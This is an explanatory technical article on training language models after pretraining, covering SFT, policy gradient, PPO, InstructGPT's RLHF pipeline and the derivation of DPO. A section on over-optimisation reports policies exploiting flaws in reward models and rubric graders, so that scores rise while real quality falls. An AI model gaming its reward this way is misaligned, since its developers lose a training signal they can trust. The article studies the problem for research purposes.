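# Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning: RLHF, DPO, GRPO and negative-aware fine-tuning

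## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each do to a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways to train a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are example answers from a person or a stronger model. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

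Developers usually use both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the recipe behind early chat assistants, starts with SFT and then trains the model against a score that reflects people's preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of preferences without a separate scoring model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores several answers to the same question against each other, and negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) extends a supervised loss to wrong answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found a steady move towards pipelines that combine the two.

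### The probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, its last layer produces one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. To write, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

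$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the policy: the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The word comes from RL, where a policy chooses an action in each state. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, spell out the match: the text so far is the state and the next token is the action.

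These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36, but a 500-token solution in which every token has probability 0.9 has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and give the 500-token solution a manageable log-likelihood of −52.7.

### Learning from demonstrations

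SFT raises the log-likelihood of demonstrations. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), which applies the method to expert solutions of physics problems, writes the loss for a demonstration $y^*$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

The supervised fine-tuning loss for a demonstration is the sum of its tokens' negative log-probabilities. Training lowers the average of this loss over a dataset. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the formula for how a training step changes the softmax inputs at a single token position. The step raises the demonstrated token's input in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's input in proportion to that token's probability. The increase is therefore proportional to 0.8 if the model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.2, but only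 to 0.05 if the probability was 0.95.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that SFT gives every demonstration the same weight, including those the model has already mastered, and that this adds noise that slows learning on the harder ones. The weights are equal, but a token's gradient shrinks as its probability nears 1, so the problem is probably smaller than the equal weights suggest.

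Another weakness is that during SFT the model always predicts the next token after the demonstrator's text, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. Demonstrations seldom show how to continue from text like that. Jiang and colleagues trace compounding errors to this mismatch. Researchers knew about it long before language models, from robots and other systems that imitate experts.

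### Learning from a reward

RL replaces the demonstration with a reward, a number $r(x, y)$ that scores an answer. In RLHF the reward comes from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. For mathematics and code, an automatic check called a verifier can often provide the reward instead, by marking an answer right (1) or wrong (0).

*Euston* (2026), a project to stop a model from agreeing with false mathematical statements, used a very simple verifier. A few lines of code extract the final boxed expression from each answer and give a reward of 1 if it matches the correct label, True or False. No judge reads the text, so flattering prose doesn't raise the reward. But the training statements come in true–false pairs, so a model that guessed blindly would get the full reward half the time.

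The aim of RL is the highest possible average reward over answers that the model itself writes. For one prompt,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The parameters appear only in the probabilities, so those are all that one has to differentiate. The sum runs over every possible answer, far too many to list, and the trick is to turn its gradient back into an average that sampling can estimate. Since the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and

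$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) &= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, one samples answers, multiplies each answer's log-likelihood gradient by its reward, and averages the results. This estimator, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds the later algorithms from it step by step. Because the reward is only a multiplier, its own gradient can be unknown, as *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out. A string match can therefore supply the reward as well as a neural network can.

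### Whose answers, and what weight

With its sign reversed, so that it also points uphill, the SFT gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ over the demonstrations. That is the policy gradient with different texts and a reward of 1. Both updates have the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which answer $y_i$ becomes more likely, and the weight $w_i$ sets the size of the step. A negative weight makes the answer less likely. Describing a method therefore requires knowing whose answers it uses and what weight it gives each one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compares six methods this way, calling the source of the answers the "data source" and the weight the "gradient coefficient". Later work splits the expression into four parts.

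This description leaves out some details. *DeepSeekMath* also divides each answer's sum by its length, so a token in a 400-token answer counts half as much as one in a 200-token answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this division to common coding practice, since the formal derivation does not include it. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* cautions that two methods with equal gradients at one moment may have different objectives, because the token weights may change with the model at every step.

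To illustrate the weights, suppose a model samples eight answers to one maths question and a verifier marks two correct. The pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct, is 2/8, or 0.25. Suppose also that a textbook contains a worked solution.

SFT on this demonstration gives a weight of 1 to the textbook's solution, which the model did not write, and does not use the eight samples. Plain policy gradient instead trains on the samples, weighted by the verifier's marks: 1 for each of the two correct answers and 0 for each of the six wrong ones. The wrong answers therefore contribute nothing to the update, as in rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on the model's own answers after a filter has removed the wrong ones. In this simple form, policy gradient also applies one weight to a whole answer, so if a correct answer makes an error on line three and recovers on line six, both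 lines get the same weight.

### Baselines and advantages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes variance as the central difficulty of REINFORCE, because it makes the gradient hard to estimate well even though the formula is easy to write down. With eight samples per question, for example, the update can vary widely by chance. If the model's true chance of solving the question is 0.25, about one batch in ten will contain no correct answer, in which case plain policy gradient makes no update, while about one in nine will contain four or more correct answers.

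The usual remedy is a baseline, a number $b(x)$ that the algorithm subtracts from the reward of every answer to the prompt. As long as it does not depend on the answer, the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

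Subtracting the baseline from the reward gives the advantage, $A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x)$, which measures how much better an answer scored than the baseline. A natural baseline is the model's average reward on the prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, that average is the pass rate, so in the example each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The six wrong answers now contribute to the update, which makes them less likely.

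| Text | SFT on the demonstration | Plain policy gradient | Policy gradient with baseline 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook solution | 1 | unused | unused |
| Each of the 2 correct samples | unused | 1 | 0.75 |
| Each of the 6 wrong samples | unused | 0 | −0.25 |

The same identity explains why a weight of 1 on every answer is enough to train the model in SFT, but would have no effect on average if the model had written the answers itself. On the model's own answers, the weight is only a constant baseline, so the average update is zero. Demonstrations come from a different distribution, and the update pulls the model towards it.

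### On-policy and off-policy answers

Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an older or different model. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats SFT as an off-policy RL algorithm in which a teacher writes the answers and the advantage is always 1.

Jiang and colleagues recast SFT as on-policy RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ when a sampled answer matches the demonstration exactly, and 0 otherwise. For a demonstration with a probability of $10^{-23}$, the reward would be $10^{23}$, but in practice the model would never sample that answer. SFT trains on the demonstration directly, so it can teach a solution the model would not have found by itself. According to Zhao and colleagues, the strength of on-policy training is that it updates the model in situations that the model's own writing leads to, where the updates can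 correct its actual mistakes.

Real RL runs are mostly a little off-policy. Sampling is slow, so developers often take between one and four gradient steps on each batch, by Lambert's count, and after the first step the model has already moved away from the version that wrote the answers. The correction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

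$$\rho(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Multiplying each weight by $\rho$ restores the on-policy gradient on average. If the current model is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to write an answer, that answer's weight is multiplied by 1.2. This becomes unstable over long answers. If each of 500 tokens becomes just 1 per cent more likely, the ratio for the whole answer reaches about 145. GRPO and the older algorithm it builds on, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compute the ratio for each token separately and remove the incentive to move it far from 1. Lambert adds that some mismatch remains even when the parameters are identical, because the sampling and training software can compute slightly different probabilities.

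### Staying near the starting point

Strong pressure towards a reward can damage a model. Lambert lists the symptoms in runs that went wrong: repeated text, sudden changes of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. Many methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a cost for moving away from it. The objective becomes

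$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. In practice one estimates it from sampled answers, as the log-likelihood under the policy minus the log-likelihood under the reference model. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy contributes log 10, or about 2.3, which lowers its reward by 0.23 when $\beta = 0.1$. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. *Euston* used 0.001 and described it as essential, with a value that low, to test whether the model had kept its general abilities.

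Most RLHF systems still had this KL penalty in 2026, but developers who train with verifiers have often dropped it. In *Lecture 10* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert names two recent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, among those trained without it. He also shows that SFT minimises a KL divergence too, but with the distributions in the opposite order, from the demonstrations to the model. That order makes the loss very large wherever the model gives almost no probability to a demonstrated answer, so SFT pushes the model to give some probability to every answer in its dataset. RL with a KL penalty doesn't require this, so the model can settle on one kind of answer that scores well.

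### Two questions for every combination

Accuracy on single answers measures only part of what a method that adds rewards gains over SFT alone, so researchers also report pass@k, or coverage, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a question with pass rate $p$ and independent samples, pass@k equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, so a pass rate of 0.25 gives a pass@8 of 0.90.

Suppose training raises that pass rate to 0.9. A single answer becomes far more reliable, but pass@8 hardly changes because the model could already find a solution in eight tries. On a different question, the pass rate might rise from 0 to 0.05. Single-answer accuracy barely changes, but pass@8 rises from 0 to 0.34, and the model can now solve a question it could not solve before. A demonstration could start such a gain, but training on that question with plain policy gradient cannot, because every weight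 is 0 when there are no correct answers.

Gains may also extend beyond the training task. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate with compass directions and were then tested with left and right. RL raised per-step accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. This result covers one rule change in one environment, so it is limited evidence for a general law, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

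Rewards can be absolute or relative. A verifier's 1 is an absolute reward because it has meaning for a single answer. A person's choice between two answers is a relative reward, and both answers may be bad. Whether the absolute level of the reward affects an update depends on whether the method subtracts a baseline. If we add 10 to all eight rewards in the example, plain policy gradient gives the correct answers a weight of 11 and the wrong ones a weight of 10. The next update then pushes up the probability of all eight, and the effect of the extra 10 cancels only over many batches. With the average reward as the baseline, the weights stay at 0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the weights ten times as large with or without a baseline, unless the method also rescales them. A drawback of subtracting the average is that if all eight answers earn the same reward, their advantages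 are zero, whether the answers are excellent or useless.

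## InstructGPT: a learned reward model and a supervised term

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more writing prompts of the same kind instead of a story. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 with SFT on demonstrations, fitted a reward model to human rankings, and then ran RL against that reward model. This sequence set the pattern for RLHF.

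### Two earlier systems

The idea of learning a reward from comparisons came from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or describe in a formula, such as a robot's backflip. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better, because people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores in some of the tasks. A network learned to predict the choices, and an RL algorithm used its predictions as the reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough for the backflip.

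Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a language model already fine-tuned with SFT. They objected that the SFT loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. This was partly because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at 6.7 billion parameters.

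### Demonstrations

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, or labellers, to write demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts. The labellers also wrote most of these prompts, and OpenAI's customers submitted the other 1,430. SFT on this dataset produced the first instruction-following model.

The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations. But training for more passes, up to 16, improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. Held-out loss was therefore a poor guide to which model people would prefer. OpenAI used the 16-pass model as the baseline for its evaluations, but started RL from a separate model trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

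### A reward model from rankings

Next, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters.

To get from scores to choices, the method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the predicted probability of that choice is

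$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of 1 point gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training minimises the negative log-probability of the labellers' actual choices. For one prompt with $K$ ranked answers, the loss is

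$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning with human choices as the labels. A training step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the choice. With the preferred answer 1 point ahead, the push is proportional to 0.27, and with it 1 point behind, to 0.73. SFT scales its push on a demonstrated token in the same way.

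Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch solved this and saved computation, since the network processed each answer only once.

Suppose a labeller ranks the eight sampled answers to the maths question only by whether they are correct. Of the 28 pairs, 12 contain one correct and one wrong answer. The other 16 are ties, which Ouyang and colleagues dropped. The reward model learns from the 12 pairs to score correct answers higher than wrong ones, but the loss doesn't determine what score a correct answer should have, because adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores before starting RL so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

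The reward model predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied its data 72.4% of the time, and other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time. Labellers in the first group agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a model probably could not have predicted their choices much more accurately.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

RL used 31,144 new prompts from customers and no further human labels. The policy wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. From that score the algorithm subtracted a KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference model:

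$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \beta = 0.02.$$

For example, a 40-token answer might score 1.5, with a log-likelihood of −40 under the policy and −60 under the SFT model. The difference is 20, so the penalty is 0.4 and the final reward is 1.1. A second answer scores only 1.3, but its log-likelihoods are −48 and −50, so its penalty is 0.04 and its final reward is 1.26, higher than the first answer's. The first answer loses its lead because the policy is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as the SFT model to write it. This is an average factor of only about 1.65 per token.

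According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. In the InstructGPT experiments, labellers gave the best ratings to models trained with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to those trained with $\beta$ at 0 or 2.

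### The value network

InstructGPT maximises this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO needs an advantage for every token, and a single baseline for the whole answer cannot show which tokens helped. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value network $V$, which uses the prompt and the text so far to predict the reward still to come.

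Write $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, and $R_t$ for the reward that arrives at that position. In InstructGPT, $R_t$ is that token's share of the KL penalty, plus the reward model's score at the last token. The advantage builds on the surprise at each step:

$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

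The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the value network. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction at that point. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is only the prediction error at the current step.

In the maths example, with a verifier's 1 or 0 as the reward and no KL penalty, a good value network would predict 0.25 before the answer begins. Suppose a token that completes the right equation raises the prediction to 0.6, and the final answer is correct. With $\lambda = 1$, that token gets an advantage of 0.75 and the next token gets 0.4. With $\lambda = 0$, the token that completes the equation gets 0.35, and a later mistake that lowered the prediction would get a negative advantage even if the model still reached the correct answer.

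The value network learns by regression on the rewards that followed. Stiennon and colleagues kept its parameters separate from the policy's because updates to the value network could otherwise damage the policy early in training. InstructGPT's value network had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. The method therefore uses four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

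### Clipping

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, so it multiplies each token's advantage by that token's likelihood ratio $\rho_t$. Without a limit, the objective would reward pushing this ratio very far from 1. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. InstructGPT used $\epsilon = 0.2$, a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The table uses the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 from the maths example.

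| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.975 | 0.900 | No further push up |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.600 | Still pushed up |
| −0.25 | 0.7 | −0.175 | −0.200 | No further push down |
| −0.25 | 1.3 | −0.325 | −0.300 | Still pushed down |

The rows differ because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. When a good token's ratio has risen past 1.2, the clipped term is smaller and constant, so its gradient is zero. When a good token has become less likely by accident, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient remains and can correct the mistake.

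Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty in place of clipping averaged 0.74. Without either, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. These were small networks controlling simulated robots, so the results show why PPO became popular but are weak evidence of how much clipping matters for a language model. InstructGPT took only eight gradient steps on each batch of 512 answers and went through each batch once.

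Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain how far the policy moves. Clipping compares the policy with a version from at most a few steps earlier, so small changes can still add up over a long run, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the SFT model throughout training.

### The full objective

After the first RL runs, Ouyang and colleagues found that the model had become worse at several standard language tasks. They added a term for the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text and named the result PPO-ptx. The objective to maximise is

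$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data and $\gamma = 27.8$. PPO handles the first part with clipped steps and the value network. The second part is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, applied to pretraining text in place of demonstrations. For each small batch, the training program computed the two gradients in turn and added them. It used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time.

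InstructGPT therefore uses supervised learning in three places. SFT on demonstrations produces the initial model for RL, which is also the reference model in the KL penalty. Supervised learning on human choices produces the reward model $r_\phi$. The likelihood term adds supervised learning to the RL stage by raising the probability of text that the policy did not generate and the reward model did not score.

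### Human preferences

Labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

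For the largest model, RL with PPO-ptx took about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining.

The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred the resulting models to the SFT model less than 30% of the time, although the SFT model was trained on only about 13,000 prompts. Public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification, while more than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

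The result against the SFT model is good evidence that the whole training procedure worked, but it does not isolate the effect of RL, because InstructGPT also benefited from rankings on 33,207 prompts that the SFT model never used. A fairer test would put the same labelling effort into more demonstrations for the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to make that comparison for their summaries but could not afford it. Most of the labellers who judged InstructGPT had also supplied training data for it, though a separate group who had supplied none reached similar verdicts.

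### Benchmark losses and their repair

The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose a sensible continuation. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO without the likelihood term | PPO-ptx |
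|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO alone lost about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. The likelihood term recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on translation and DROP, with little change in how often labellers preferred the model's answers. It helped much less on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5 in that setting, the SFT model 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so most of the loss was already present after SFT.

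A stronger KL penalty, though simpler, did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference, and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The reward also fell sharply. With the likelihood term, a coefficient of 20 or more was enough to restore both scores. This is probably because the penalty acts only on answers to customers' prompts, so it gives the model little information about how to behave on other text, while the likelihood term trains directly on a sample of that text.

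### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want, and RL searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. InstructGPT showed a small sign of this problem when it sometimes gave long, hedging replies to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labellers had rewarded expressions of uncertainty and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

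Further training against the reward model leads to over-optimisation, in which the score continues to rise while the answers get worse. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against an early reward model improved their summaries, but heavy training made them so bad that people tended to prefer summaries with lower scores.

Measuring the effect precisely would have required a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling,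 which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ differ between the two curves, and $\beta'$ is unrelated to the penalty's coefficient. $\alpha$ measures the early gain, and $\beta'$ measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$, so halving $\beta'$ doubles the distance the policy can move before the score falls. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. A larger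 policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random error in the proxy explains some of this. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any rise in the proxy score is real and half is noise. Noise of this kind would never make the gold score fall, so the decline means that either the errors have a different distribution or the policy finds answers that the proxy systematically misjudges.

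Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving away sooner, much as ending the run early would. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and it seems to conflict with the InstructGPT experiments, in which training without a penalty gave poor human ratings. Both results could hold if the InstructGPT runs without a penalty continued past the point where quality peaked.

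How far a policy can go also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ (here a distance, where earlier it was a number of answers). In simplified form it is

$$\text{gain} \;\lesssim\; \sigma_r \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\, \log(pM)\}},$$

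where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of true quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning starts from a standard fact: the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. A divergence of $K$ allows the policy to pick roughly the best of $e^K$ answers, which gives the first limit. The second arises because $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ answers, so the policy cannot do better than the best relevant one among those.

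To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, even when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. With growth this slow, more data is unlikely to fix a reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit in the formula by only about 40% if $p = 1$. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the formula still needs to be tested with RL training.

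Over-optimisation appears in current RL runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rubric rewards, where a language model marks an answer against a list of written criteria. In a run on medical questions, the score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. A run on science questions lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern in DPO.

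### Where developers still use learned reward models

For mathematics and code, the reward model has largely been replaced by a verifier, a program that checks the answer. It gives the same answer the same score every time and takes very little compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever possible, and to use a learned reward model when no program can check the answer, such as when judging whether a reply is helpful. Rubrics are now used for some of these tasks too, although *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that they depend heavily on the quality of the model that does the grading.

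Open-ended conversation remains the main use of RLHF, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which trained several models with the same recipe, changing only the prompts and the type of reward. Conversation improved only with a reward model, and stayed poor with a verifier whichever prompts were used. When training mixed chat and mathematics prompts under a single reward model, the models kept their gains in mathematics and achieved most of the possible improvement in conversation.

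## Direct preference optimisation: preferences turned into a classification loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without using a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the objective behind InstructGPT, a reward minus a KL penalty. It shows that a supervised loss on pairs of answers leads to the same optimal policy if people choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Of the four networks in InstructGPT's RL stage, DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

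### From the objective to the loss

For one prompt, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

If the policy can be any distribution over answers, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

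To see why, take the logarithm of the first equation and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence has its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

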